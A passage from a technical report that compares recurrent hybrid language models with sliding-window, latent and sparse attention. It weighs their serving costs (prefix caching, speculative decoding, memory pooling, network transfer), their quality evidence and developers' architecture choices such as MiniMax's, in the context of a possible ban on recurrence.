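The timings so far come from single machines running simple tests. A commercial service also reuses work between requests, guesses tokens ahead of time and fits as many requests as it can into each GPU's memory. Engineers designed these methods around the fixed entries of a KV cache, so they all need changes to work with a recurrent state, which the server overwrites at every token. Most of the public evidence on those changes comes from vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for serving language models.

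### Reusing a shared prompt

Many requests begin with the same text. A company's chatbot puts the same instructions before every question, and a coding agent resends its whole history after each tool call. With prefix caching, the server keeps the KV cache of text it has already processed and runs prefill only on the new part. This is easy with attention layers. If a new request shares its first 5,000 tokens with an earlier one, the server reuses the first 5,000 cache entries and ignores the rest.

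A server cannot cut a recurrent state in this way. *HiState* (2026) gives an example in which the server has kept only the state after token 7, and a new request matches the old text up to token 5. The KV entries up to token 5 are still usable, but the state already includes tokens 6 and 7, which the server cannot remove. It has to process the shared tokens again unless it saved a copy of the state, called a checkpoint, at or before token 5.

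One checkpoint of Qwen3.5-4B takes about 49 MiB, roughly 1,500 times as much as the KV cache for one token, according to *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (2026). SGLang therefore saves only one every 8,192 tokens by default. This adds an average of about 6 KB per token to the model's 33 KB of cache, for a total of 39 KB, still far less than the all-attention version's 131 KB. But if a match ends at a random point, the server has to recompute about 4,000 shared tokens on average.

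Placing checkpoints closer together wastes less computation but uses more memory. With a checkpoint every 528 tokens, Qwen3.5-4B would need about 130 KB per token of stored text, which would eliminate the hybrid's memory advantage. The extra memory is needed only for text the server stores for reuse, since a running request needs just one working state.

The figure of 528 is realistic because it is vLLM's default grid spacing for the related Qwen3.5-9B. The default for Falcon-H1-7B is 1,568. On four public workloads, *FrontierReplay* (2026) found that the grid missed 2–8% of the reusable tokens with the Qwen model and 6–20% with Falcon.

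Those losses matter most where services reuse a lot of text. Suppose 90% of prompt tokens are reusable. An attention-only server then processes the other 10%, while a hybrid that misses 8% of the reusable tokens processes about 17%, or 72% more. For prompts of 8,000 tokens, where recurrence saves Qwen3.5-4B about 15% of the arithmetic per token, the misses would add more arithmetic than recurrence saves. At 128,000 tokens, where recurrence saves 60%, the hybrid would still do less arithmetic overall.

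Engineers can choose more carefully where to place checkpoints. For Kimi K3, SGLang keeps only a few checkpoints along each stored text and adds one where two requests diverge, because later requests are likely to diverge there too. vLLM (2026) called prefix caching the hardest part of supporting K3. K3's states fill blocks of several thousand tokens, and two requests that shared almost their entire prompt could fail to match because the shared part did not end at a block boundary. vLLM now lets matches end at finer intervals inside a block. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an option to keep one extra checkpoint near the end of the prompt.

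Another approach rebuilds the state when a request needs it. *FrontierReplay* logs the inputs to the recurrent layers over a short stretch of text and reruns only their updates, which gives an exact checkpoint where the match ends. *Tail-Replay* (2026) stores no checkpoints and reconstructs the state from the last part of the shared text, on the assumption that older information has faded. That may be risky for some parts of a model, since *DASC* (2026) found that recurrent heads differ widely in how long they retain information. *DASC* instead saves checkpoints only for the parts with long memories, and its conservative settings nearly match the quality of full checkpoints.

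### Undoing rejected guesses

In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass, so it reads its weights once for several tokens instead of once for each. It keeps the tokens before the first wrong one and discards the rest. On a chat workload with K3, LMSYS found that the model typically rejected five of the eight tokens it checked.

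An attention layer undoes a rejected draft token by dropping its cache entry. A recurrent layer has already mixed the token into its state, so vLLM and SGLang saved a separate copy of the state for every draft token. Zou and Zhong (2026) calculate in *KVBuffer* that four draft tokens take up an extra 295 MB per user in Qwen3-Next.

With one user, these copies do little harm. PyTorch's *Hybrid Models Meet SGLang* (2025) reports that Qwen3-Next sped up from 257 to 307 tokens per second when the draft window grew from two tokens to three. In large batches, the copies can cancel the benefit. *ReplaySSM* (Liou, Nover and colleagues, 2026) tested Nemotron-3-Super, a Mamba-2 hybrid with 120 billion weights, serving 256 users on one B300 GPU. Ordinary decoding produced 6,807 tokens per second. Processing two tokens per step raised throughput to 9,551, but processing eight lowered it to 5,644.

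**Storing inputs instead of states.** ReplaySSM avoids the copies by writing the state less often. If S_old is a saved state and h tokens have followed it, the current state is

S = (a_1 a_2 … a_h) S_old + sum over j ≤ h of (a_(j+1) … a_h) v_j k_j^T

The server keeps the saved state S_old and a short list of recent keys, values and decay factors, and computes each output from both. Every 16 tokens it folds the list into the saved state. To reject a draft token, it just drops the end of the list. The outputs are the same as before, apart from rounding. Gated DeltaNet works the same way if the list holds its corrected values.

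This also speeds up ordinary decoding, because it removes most of the state writes. Over 16 tokens, a recurrent layer needs 16 reads, one write and some traffic for the list, instead of 16 reads and 16 writes.

The saving is substantial because the state causes more memory traffic than its fixed size suggests. In Nemotron-3-Super, each recurrent layer's state takes 4 MiB per user, as much as an attention layer's 8-bit cache for 8,000 tokens. The model moves each state twice per token, so a recurrent layer causes more traffic than an attention layer until the text reaches about 16,000 tokens. Because the model has five recurrent layers for each attention layer, the recurrent layers together cause more traffic until about 80,000 tokens. ReplaySSM lowers the threshold for a single layer from 16,000 tokens to roughly 9,000.

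Liou and colleagues compared ReplaySSM with a tuned version of vLLM on four hybrids, two with 4 billion weights and two with about 120 billion. Ordinary decoding became 1.20 to 1.47 times as fast with 256 users, but its speed hardly changed with one user. In speculative decoding, the two larger models produced about 1.8 times as many tokens per second as with vLLM's method.

The 1.8 figure is probably higher than a real service would see. It was measured with both methods at four tokens per step, while vLLM's method did best on Nemotron-3-Super at two. The answers were also only 256 tokens long, and in longer texts the attention layers, which ReplaySSM does not speed up, take a larger share of the time.

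Zou and Zhong developed a very similar method, KVBuffer, and measured almost the same gains in ordinary decoding, 1.18 to 1.47 times, on the same four models. In speculative decoding with four draft tokens, a Qwen3.5-4B server could handle five times as many requests at once, because each request needed one state instead of five. Throughput rose by up to 1.9 times. KVBuffer can also work without a state for texts shorter than about 150 tokens, where reading all the keys and values takes less work.

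The gain from storing inputs depends on how a server implements it. In SGLang's version for K3, it cuts the memory for draft tokens by a factor of about 32, which makes room for more users, but LMSYS reports no change in the time per step. That version doesn't reduce writes as much because it still updates the state after every round of checking.

**Smaller states.** Liou and colleagues also avoided the accuracy problem that Shin saw with 8-bit states. They rounded numbers up or down at random, so that the errors cancel out on average, but only when the server wrote the state. Across the four models, 8-bit states then changed average scores on three benchmarks by about one point or less. With 4-bit states, the average on GPQA-Diamond fell by 13 points. Keeping a second, more precise copy for the updates reduced that loss to about 2 points.

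### Two kinds of memory in one GPU

A server stores the KV cache in many small blocks and each user's recurrent state in one large block. In Nemotron Nano 12B v2, 16 tokens of cache take 64 KiB and a state takes 2.57 MiB, according to PyTorch's *Hybrid Models as First-Class Citizens in vLLM* (2025). The server has to divide its memory between the two without knowing whether many short requests or a few long ones will arrive.

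vLLM's older version made the operator set a maximum number of simultaneous requests. Too high a number could crash the server, and too low a number left memory unused. The newer version draws both kinds of memory from one pool. To make this work, its engineers enlarged the attention blocks until each was as big as a state, which took 672 tokens per block in this model. These large blocks are also the reason for the coarse checkpoint grid.

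On prompts of 32,000 tokens, the newer version raised throughput by 2–18% for the Nemotron model and by up to 91% for IBM's small granite-4.0-h-tiny. Much of the improvement came from reducing the launch overhead that had also slowed recurrent models in the single-machine tests. Granite's gain required no change to the model or the hardware, so earlier comparisons on similar software may have understated the throughput hybrids can reach.

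SGLang at first used two separate memory pools in a fixed proportion. Nguyen (2026) simulated this arrangement in *Asymmetric Virtual Memory Paging for Hybrid Mamba-Transformer Inference* and counted 1,221 out-of-memory failures at the default proportion and 552 with equal pools. Nguyen's system moves capacity between the pools when one runs out. It had 510 failures, 7.6% fewer than the better fixed split, and completed 1.83 to 13.3 times as many requests per second.

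The throughput figures are weak evidence about real services. Nguyen tested a Python prototype of the memory manager on one consumer graphics card, without running a language model, and only imitated the designs of vLLM and SGLang. The 13.3-fold gain also came on a workload where the new system had slightly more failures than the fixed split, so better use of memory cannot explain it. In July 2026, SGLang added an optional single memory pool, which states fill from one end and cache entries from the other.

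### Sending the cache to another machine

Large services often run prefill and decode on different machines, with chips suited to each stage, so the prefill machine has to send the cache across a network. Hybrids have a smaller cache to send, an advantage that tests on one machine don't measure.

*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from Moonshot and Tsinghua University, measured how fast a server with eight H200 GPUs produces data to send, in gigabits per second.

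| Model | Layers besides full or latent attention | 1K tokens | 32K tokens | 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | none | 4.94 | 59.93 | 47.82 |
| Qwen3-235B | none | 4.12 | 33.35 | 21.50 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Gated DeltaNet | 4.13 | 8.25 | 7.47 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | sliding-window attention | 0.82 | 4.66 | 4.71 |
| Kimi Linear | Kimi Delta Attention | 1.19 | 3.87 | 4.88 |
| Ring-2.5-1T | Lightning Attention | 7.27 | 2.59 | 1.46 |

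A cluster of 512 such GPUs reading 32,000-token prompts would need 3,800 gigabits per second of network capacity for MiniMax-M2.5 and about 170 for Ring-2.5-1T. Ordinary links between data centres can carry the smaller amount, so an operator could put the prefill machines wherever suitable chips are available.

Recurrence accounts for only part of the difference. For Ring-2.5-1T, *Prefill-as-a-Service* attributes a reduction of about 4.5 times to latent attention and about 8 times to the hybrid ratio, for a total of roughly 36 times. A ban would leave the reduction from latent attention. MiMo-V2-Flash has no recurrent layers, and at 32,000 tokens it still sends 13 times less data per second than MiniMax-M2.5. These rates also make slow models look better, since a server that takes longer to read a prompt produces its data more slowly. On short prompts the order can reverse. At 1,000 tokens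 Ring-2.5-1T sends more than either attention-only model, because it has to send its whole state however short the text is.

Moonshot and Tsinghua also estimated the benefit for an internal hybrid with a trillion weights, built like Kimi Linear. They compared 96 H20 GPUs with a combination of 32 faster H200s for long prompts and 64 H20s in another cluster. The combination had 54% higher throughput, but H200s cost more, and at equal cost the gain was about 15%. The team calculated these results from measured speeds instead of running the whole system under live traffic.

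Even this setup would probably not need recurrence. The hybrid used 13 of the 100 gigabits per second available between the clusters. Its published sizes imply about 174 MiB of state plus 17 KiB of cache per token. With latent attention in every layer, the cache would grow four times as fast, and an average long request of 44,000 tokens would send about 3 GB instead of 0.9 GB. The link would then carry roughly 40 gigabits per second, which leaves room for bursts. But the prefill machines would do more arithmetic, so some of the 15% could still disappear.

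### Which costs will last

Many of the obstacles seem to come from immature software. In November 2025, vLLM's prefix caching for Mamba-2 hybrids was still experimental. By July 2026, it could reuse K3's prompts at fine intervals, although its developers were still testing this with prefill and decode on separate machines. vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Flash* instructions now combine separate prefill and decode with speculative decoding for a model that uses Kimi Delta Attention. According to Liou and colleagues, the model's developer, Z.ai, uses ReplaySSM in its production service. MiniMax named prefix caching and speculative decoding among its reasons for returning to full attention in 2025, and both objections are weaker now.

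Recurrent layers overwrite their state, so a server that uses them will always have to store checkpoints or repeat some work that attention layers avoid. This overhead will be greatest in services that reuse long prompts in unpredictable places. For long texts with many users, most of the decoding gain measured in the laboratory probably remains, and ReplaySSM may add to it, since most earlier tests used code that wrote the state at every token. For short chats the gain was already small, and moving the state to and from memory can turn it into a loss.

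No operator appears to have published live-traffic measurements comparing a hybrid with an attention-only version of the same model. According to Hyperstack, a cloud company, Moonshot says that Kimi Delta Attention with prefix caching lets it offer K3 at a highly competitive price. That is a seller's claim, and K3's price also reflects latent attention and a very sparse design.

A developer who replaced recurrent layers with sliding-window attention would have a milder version of the same problem. To resume from an earlier point, a layer with a 128-token window needs only the entries for the 128 tokens before that point. With the attention dimensions of Qwen3.5-4B, these entries take up about 0.5 MB per layer, compared with 2 MB for a recurrent state. The entries never change, so the server can undo a rejected token by dropping its entry, if it has kept the few older entries that come back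 into the window.

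## How far attention can be made cheaper without recurrence

Sliding windows are one of several ways to make attention cheaper that a rule against recurrence would leave open. Most of these methods combine, because the size of a KV cache is a product:

cache = tokens × layers that store them × entries per token × numbers per entry × bits per number

DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) points out that savings on the middle three factors multiply. Recurrent layers reduce only the number of layers that store the text. A developer under a ban could still work on the other factors and also reduce that number by replacing most full-attention layers with sliding-window layers.

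### Windows in place of recurrent layers

A sliding-window layer with a window of 128 tokens stores 128 entries and compares each new token with only those entries, however long the text is. A few full-attention layers give the model access to everything further back.

*ZGCM-1* (2026) describes an open model with 7 billion weights, 27 window layers and 5 full-attention layers, and compares the cache it needs at 256K tokens with that of two similarly sized alternatives. The model needs 5 GiB, a hybrid with 21 Gated DeltaNet layers and 7 attention layers needs 7 GiB, and a model with full attention in all 32 layers needs 32 GiB.

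The window design needs less memory than the recurrent hybrid only because it has fewer full-attention layers. Each full-attention layer stores 4 KiB per token, or 1 GiB at this length, so each design's total in GiB matches its number of full-attention layers. The 27 windows together add about 14 MB. A Gated DeltaNet hybrid with 5 attention layers would also need roughly 5 GiB. Replacing a full-attention layer with a window or a recurrent layer therefore saves practically the same amount of memory, and the total depends on how many full-attention layers the model still needs.

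The window design also trained 1.13 times as fast as full attention at 4K tokens and 3.94 times as fast at 256K. In short trials on 10 billion tokens, it matched full attention's training loss of 1.93. But those trials used texts of 4,096 tokens, which are too short to measure what a model loses over long distances.

Xiaomi sells access to a much larger model of this kind, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which has 10 full-attention layers and 60 layers with a 128-token window. *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series* (Xiaomi, 2026) reports that the model's cache and attention computation are about one seventh of full attention's. This is the developer's own figure, but it follows directly from the layer counts. The sevenfold reduction is close to the eightfold ceiling of Han and colleagues' larger recurrent hybrid.

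Xiaomi adds that the gains are marginal for short texts. Window hybrids have also had problems with immature software. The version of SGLang that Xiaomi started from stored the full text for every layer, including the window layers, so to get the gains its engineers had to build separate memory pools for the two kinds of layer.

### Whether windows match recurrence in quality

Two teams have trained window hybrids and recurrent hybrids under the same conditions, and their results differ. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) alternated full-attention layers with one of six efficient alternatives: windows of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens, Lightning Attention, Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet. They trained on texts of 16,000 tokens, fitted curves to the results of models with up to 159 million weights, and checked the curves on larger models.

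All six hybrids predicted ordinary text about as well as full attention did. On words that depend on distant text, the hybrids differed early in training, with the 2,048-token window clearly the worst, but their results moved toward the same level as training went on.

To find out why, Qiao and colleagues restricted parts of the trained models to roughly the last 2,048 tokens. Restricting the full-attention layers made predictions on long texts much worse. Restricting the other layers made little difference, even when these were Gated DeltaNet layers, whose state could in principle carry information from the whole text. So the recurrent layers in these models were doing much the same local work as a window. The large window seems to have slowed learning because it already covered most of what the model needed to predict the next word, so training did less to teach the full-attention layers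 to search further back.

Neither *Kimi Linear* nor Merrill and colleagues settled whether removing explicit position signals from the attention layers also helps without recurrence. Qiao and colleagues tested this in a window hybrid with 0.66 billion weights. Its RULER score at 32K tokens rose from 41.9 to 47.0, while full attention scored 43.9. The part of the gain that comes from removing position signals therefore probably does not require recurrent layers.

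Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, found a less favourable result for windows. They trained models of 376 million to 1 billion weights on texts of 4,000 tokens, then continued for 5 billion tokens on texts of 32,000. After the first phase, hybrids with 128-token windows handled texts beyond the training length better than hybrids with Gated DeltaNet or a related recurrent layer, GLA. After the second phase, the recurrent hybrids handled such texts better. The recurrent hybrids also did better within the training length in both phases.

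The training schedule may explain the disagreement. Qiao and colleagues used long texts from the start and found that differences fade with enough training. Liu and colleagues, like most developers, added long texts only in a brief final phase, and its five billion tokens may be too few for a window hybrid's full-attention layers to catch up. They found that enlarging the window for that phase helped, so a developer could recover some of the loss by training the model differently.

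They also improved the recurrent hybrids' handling of very long texts by limiting the recurrent layers to a recent window of text. After training on 4,000-token texts, such a model passed a simple retrieval test at 64,000 tokens every time. This fits Qiao and colleagues' finding that full attention does most of the retrieval from distant text.

Both studies used small models. The main evidence that sliding windows are worse than recurrence comes from Olmo Hybrid, which has 7 billion weights. It replaced an older model's sliding-window layers with Gated DeltaNet and matched that model's loss with 35% fewer tokens. Qiao and colleagues saw no such gap, but the largest model in their curves was more than 40 times smaller than Olmo Hybrid, and half of its layers used full attention, compared with a quarter in Olmo Hybrid. The SambaY tests also favoured recurrence. A developer who switched to windows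 would probably need more training compute, though the increase could be anywhere from zero to about 50%.

In models with no full attention, sliding windows do badly when nothing else covers the distant text, but so do many recurrent layers. In *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026) limited every layer of 11 existing transformers to the first 4 tokens and the 60 most recent ones, without retraining, and compared the results with versions that other teams had converted to linear attention. The windowed models kept 93% of the originals' score on MMLU, slightly more than models converted with the best method. One of the 11, QwQ-32B, has identical scores with and without the window on all six tests, which suggests a mistake in its row of the results table.

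With the small window, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on writing out solutions to school mathematics problems fell from 75.6% to 0%. A 512-token window raised it only to 41.7%, while the better of two linear-attention versions scored 29.6%. In a simple test of finding one fact in 4,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B with a 128-token window succeeded 12.6% of the time, and two linear-attention conversions almost never did. These conversions used little training, so their results are weak evidence of what recurrent models can do. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues also left out hybrids with full-attention layers, which developers would actually build.

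### Smaller entries in the cache

Latent attention reduces the numbers stored per entry. Instead of storing a key and a value for every KV head, the layer multiplies the token's vector x by a matrix that shrinks it to a short vector c, and stores only c. Each head's key and value can be derived from it:

c = W_down x,  k = W_K c,  v = W_V c

During decode, the server can transform the query once and compare it directly with the stored vectors, without rebuilding the keys, because q · (W_K c) equals (W_Kᵀ q) · c. This requires more arithmetic. In a model like Kimi K3, each head compares 512 numbers per earlier token, whereas an ordinary head of size 128 would compare 128. Decode usually has spare computing capacity for this, but training does not. In the ZGCM-1 trials, latent attention processed 7,645 tokens per second on each GPU, compared with 9,566 for the window design, and its loss was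 no better.

Latent attention still stores something for every token in every layer, so its cache keeps growing with the text.

**Storing each number in fewer bits** shrinks the cache further. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses 4 bits per number plus an 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers, or 4.5 bits per number in total, a little over half of what its predecessor used. DeepSeek trained the model with rounded values during the later stages of training and reports only marginal losses. It kept the sliding-window entries at 8 bits because they are more sensitive to rounding. Lower precision suits attention better than recurrence because errors in a recurrent state can build up, as Shin found.

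*TriAttention* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that varies precision with distance. Each head compares a token with nearby text at 8 bits and with more distant text at 4 bits, and skips everything beyond a second boundary except the start of the prompt. Before the model goes into use, the method tests different boundaries on sample texts and picks those that change the layers' output least for a given amount of computation. In the developers' own tests, generation was up to 2.65 times as fast as with a 16-bit baseline. They also report a factor of 7.88, but against slower attention code. As with sliding windows, a head that skips distant text cannot reach it directly, even when a question depends on it.

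### Reading only the relevant parts

Sparse attention avoids this weakness by making a new selection from the history for each token. An indexer that takes little compute scores the whole history, and the layer then runs ordinary attention on the highest-scoring entries.

*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that MiniMax uses in its M3 model. For each token, the layer computes four short index queries, one for each group of heads that shares keys and values, and compares them with one index key per earlier token. It then divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens, gives each block the score of its highest-scoring token, and keeps the 16 best blocks for each group, always including the current block. Each group then applies full attention to only those 2,048 tokens.

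The layer has 64 query heads of size 128. In a text of n tokens, the average number of operations per token in one layer is

full attention: 16,384 × n

sparse attention: 512 × n + 67 million

The 512 × n term counts the indexer's operations, assuming that index vectors also have 128 numbers. At a million tokens, these formulas give a ratio of 28.4, which matches the reduction that Lai and colleagues report. At that length, the indexer performs almost 90% of the remaining operations. Because its work still grows with the length of the text, the reduction approaches but never exceeds a factor of 32.

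Measured speeds improved less. On an H800 GPU at a million tokens, prefill was 14.2 times as fast as with full attention, and decode was 7.6 times as fast. Memory traffic explains the decode figure well. An index key has 128 numbers, while a token's keys and values together have 1,024. At each step, the layer has to read every index key plus the keys and values of the 2,048 selected tokens, so it can be at most 7.9 times as fast as full attention at that length.

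The quality results are good. Lai and colleagues trained two models with 109 billion weights on 3 trillion tokens each, and the sparse one beat the full-attention one on 25 of 34 measures, mostly by small margins. They tested another model on longer texts, after converting it from full attention late in training. At 128K tokens, it scored 72.1 on RULER, against 72.0 for full attention, and 45.9 on HELMET, another set of long-text tests, against 46.5. As with Kimi Linear, the largest speed-ups are for texts much longer than those in the quality tests.

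But this method doesn't save any storage. The layer may need any part of the text later, so it has to keep the whole cache, and the index keys add another eighth to its size. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that once sparse attention had cut the computation, storing and moving caches became the more prominent bottleneck.

### DeepSeek's combination

DeepSeek has gone furthest in combining these methods. Its V3.2 model added a sparse indexer to latent attention. The indexer scores an earlier entry s for the current token t with several small heads:

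score(t, s) = sum over h of w_h × ReLU(q_h · k_s)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the weights w_h depend on the current token. Even with this method, attention was still a significant computational bottleneck for long sequences, according to vLLM.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a design that also merges tokens. Some layers merge the entries of every 4 tokens into one, using a weighted average with learned weights, and then use the indexer to select which merged entries to read. Other layers merge the entries of every 128 tokens into one and read all the merged entries, only about 8,000 for a million tokens. Both kinds of layer also read a short window of recent, unmerged tokens. The layers compute each merged entry once and never feed it back into its own update, so this compression would be legal under both the narrow and the wide rule.

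DeepSeek estimates that, with a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per generated token and 10% of its cache. For the smaller V4-Flash, the figures are 10% and 7%. The V4 cache is about 2% of the size of the cache for a common form of full attention with 8 KV heads. All of these figures are DeepSeek's own calculations, not timings.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, adds sharing between layers. Some layers compute their own cache entries, while others reuse those of an earlier layer, and some also reuse that layer's selection of entries. In the second half of the network, the first indexer scans the whole history and marks a pool of candidates, for example 16,384 positions. Each later indexer searches only this pool and picks 512 entries. According to DeepSeek, the computation per generated token rises by only a quarter as the context grows from 4,000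 tokens to a million, even though the first indexer still scans the whole history.

In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the part of the cache that grows with the text takes 890 bytes per token, or 0.93 GB at a million tokens. DeepSeek's first model needed about 389 KB per token, 437 times as much, and none of the reduction comes from recurrence. Kimi K3, a recurrent hybrid, needs about 25 KB per token at 16 bits per number, roughly 28 times as much as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Its recurrent state alone takes 434 MB, as much memory as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs for about 490,000 tokens.

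The comparison shows that under a ban, a developer could still support million-token texts with a very small cache. It is not a fair test of recurrence, because K3 has five times as many weights as DeepSeek's model and more than twice as many layers, and stores its cache at higher precision. Moonshot could also apply most of DeepSeek's methods to K3's attention layers.

It's harder to tell how much this compression reduces quality. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash performs better than V4-Flash despite the smaller cache. But the newer model also has almost twice as many weights and was trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion, so the improvement doesn't prove that the compression leaves quality intact.

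The design also reduces the resources needed to reuse a stored prompt. To rebuild every layer's window entries exactly, the server would have to reprocess one window of tokens per layer. DeepSeek's server reprocesses only one window in total, which introduces a slight error that DeepSeek found had a negligible effect. The server therefore doesn't need to keep those entries on disk, and the stored cache shrinks to about an eighth the size of V4-Flash's.

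### What recurrence adds to sparse attention

A developer who already uses sparse attention could still gain by replacing some of the sparse layers with recurrent ones. The table shows how much memory one layer needs at a million tokens and how much data it moves for each new token when serving a single user. The figures assume 16 bits per number, and the first three rows use MiniMax's dimensions.

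| Layer | Memory at 1,048,576 tokens | Data moved per new token |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 2,147 MB | 2,147 MB |
| Sparse attention | 2,416 MB | 273 MB |
| Sliding window of 128 tokens | 0.3 MB | 0.3 MB |
| Latent attention, as in Kimi K3 | 1,074 MB | 1,074 MB |
| Gated DeltaNet, as in Qwen3.5-4B | 1.0 MB | 2.1 MB |
| Kimi Delta Attention, as in Kimi K3 | 3.1 MB | 6.3 MB |

Replacing a sparse layer with a recurrent one saves more than 2 GB of memory and nearly all of the traffic. DeepSeek's compression leaves much less to save, since the layers of V4.1-Flash that read distant text need only about 25 MB each on average at this length. In either case, a sliding window saves slightly more than a recurrent layer.

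Kimi K3's 69 recurrent layers reduce its memory use by a factor of 3.8 compared with using latent attention in every layer. If those layers used latent attention with a 128-token window instead, they would need about 9 MB rather than 434 MB, and the 24 existing attention layers would need as much as before. Total memory at a million tokens would be almost unchanged, so the saving does not depend on recurrence.

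Tests on already trained models also suggest that sparse attention works alongside either recurrent or window layers. Batista, Vatai and Wahib (2026), in *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs without Retraining*, limited the full-attention layers of six hybrids to recent tokens, the start of the text and the most relevant passages. Qwen3.5-4B, which has recurrent layers, decoded 1.26 times as fast at 64K tokens and 2.22 times as fast at 256K. Gemma-4-31B, which has window layers, decoded 1.22 times as fast at 128K. Average accuracy on 21 sets of long-text questions stayed within half a point of the originals, though those texts went only up to 64K tokens. The modified models were slower than the originals at short lengths, and none needed less memory because they kept the full cache.

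Recurrence can therefore improve on a window mainly in quality. A recurrent state can carry some information from far back in the text, which may be why Liu and colleagues' recurrent hybrids did better after long-text training. Recurrence may also let a model learn more from the same amount of text, as in Olmo Hybrid. Some versions of Gated DeltaNet can track a long series of changes that attention layers cannot follow in a single pass, though most current hybrids lack that ability.

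Developers might get part of this long reach from other layers. *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) treats full attention, windows and recurrent layers as complementary, with recurrence supplying a compact memory. Its own design uses summary tokens for that memory instead, and later tokens can attend to them in place of the distant text they summarise. *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) uses three such layers for every sparse layer that attends to the original text, and the summaries help select which blocks the sparse layer attends to.

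## Which architectures developers have chosen and abandoned

Small experiments can't settle whether a recurrent layer is more useful than windowed or sparse attention in a commercial model. Developers have to choose before each large training run, and a wrong choice can waste the run. Their choices are therefore evidence of how useful recurrence is, though those choices also depend on a company's staff, software and earlier models.

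Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, list the attention designs of 59 releases from 14 model families, of which 58 disclose enough to classify. They count 26 as hybrids, but that number includes models that mix full attention with sliding windows. Recurrent layers appear in none of the 6 releases from 2022–23, 6 of the 26 from 2024–25 and 9 of the 26 from 2026. (These counts place MiniMax-M2 in 2025, when it came out, and not in 2026, when its technical report did.)

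Six of the nine recurrent models from 2026 belong to the Qwen family. Without Qwen, the share of recurrent models fell from 5 of 23 to 3 of 20 in 2026. However, the list is a selection that leaves out the Ling models and has only one entry for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family.

### MiniMax's changes of course

MiniMax is the only large developer on the list that built its main models on recurrence and then dropped it. According to the Chinese technology journalist 李 (2026), in *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？*, Zhong Yiran was looking in late 2023 for a company that would try linear attention in much larger models. He had worked on it since 2021, in models of up to 15 billion weights. Zhong thought the chance of success was close to 99%, and guessed that MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, put it at about 50%. The plan would use more than 80% of the company's research and development resources.

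MiniMax first tried a model with only linear attention layers. At about 15 billion weights it performed nearly as well as a transformer, but larger versions had trouble finding exact details in long texts, the usual weakness of a fixed-size state. MiniMax therefore put back one full attention layer for every seven Lightning Attention layers. It ran about 3,700 pre-training experiments before committing to the full size of 456 billion weights. MiniMax-01 came out in January 2025 and accepted up to 4 million tokens. M1, a reasoning model with the same mix of layers, followed in June, with limits of a million tokens of input and 80,000 of output (MiniMax, 2025).

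In October 2025, MiniMax released M2, which has full attention in all 62 layers. Sun, the head of pre-training, explains the choice in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* The hybrids had matched full attention on the standard tests of the time, but at a larger scale they were clearly worse at complex multi-step reasoning. The team then built a proxy test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up.

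That did not reassure MiniMax. Sun didn't know whether the substitute test would still predict real performance in larger models, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses that nobody had tested for. Harder tasks also take far more computing to show a statistically clear difference between two designs. Numerical precision had already caused serious and unexpected problems late in M1's development, during reinforcement learning. MiniMax gave up recurrence more because it could not measure what it might be losing than because of a known defect.

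MiniMax also tried sliding windows for M2 and rejected them. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives scores for these trials, but none for the recurrent hybrid's reasoning deficit. The team replaced some of the attention in a full-attention model with sliding windows and continued training for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. The MMLU score hardly changed. On a RULER test that asks for the most common words in a text, both versions scored 99 at 32,000 tokens, but at 128,000 the window version scored 72 and the full-attention version 90. After fine-tuning, the window version was worse at fixing real software bugs (50.2 against 54.7) and much worse on one customer-service test (21.0 against 32.5), but did better on another (67.5 against 62.3).

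Sun blames the late conversion. Attention heads that retrieve distant text form early in pre-training, and later training can hardly move retrieval to other heads. The trial therefore doesn't show that windows fail in models that have them from the start. But it suggests that a developer who tried to comply with a ban by swapping layers in a finished model might have to train a replacement from the beginning.

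Full attention reduced M2's input limit to 192,000 tokens, about a fifth of M1's. MiniMax also greatly reduced the compute needed to run the rest of the model, which uses 9.8 billion active weights per token compared with M1's 45.9 billion.

In June 2026 MiniMax changed architecture again with M3, which uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers and brings back a context window of a million tokens. By then MiniMax was building models for agents, which accumulate search results, code and error messages over dozens of rounds of work. MiniMax names longer context as one of M3's main goals, and calls it an "inherent flaw" of full attention that computation grows with the square of the context length.

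MiniMax chose sparse attention over a return to recurrence. Lai and colleagues write that they wanted to reuse as much existing software and hardware as possible. A developer can also convert a full-attention model to their design with almost no loss, which was not true of the windows in the M2 trials. Sun had thought the problems of serving linear attention could be solved, and by mid-2026 others had largely solved them. But MiniMax already had a full-attention system that sparse attention could extend, and this probably mattered more.

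MiniMax's history is good evidence that a team with long experience of recurrence can build a competitive long-text model without it. It is weaker evidence that recurrence harms quality, because there are no published figures for the reasoning deficit and Lightning Attention is one of the simpler recurrent layers. Most later adopters of recurrence use layers that learn what to forget.

### Developers who adopted recurrence and kept it

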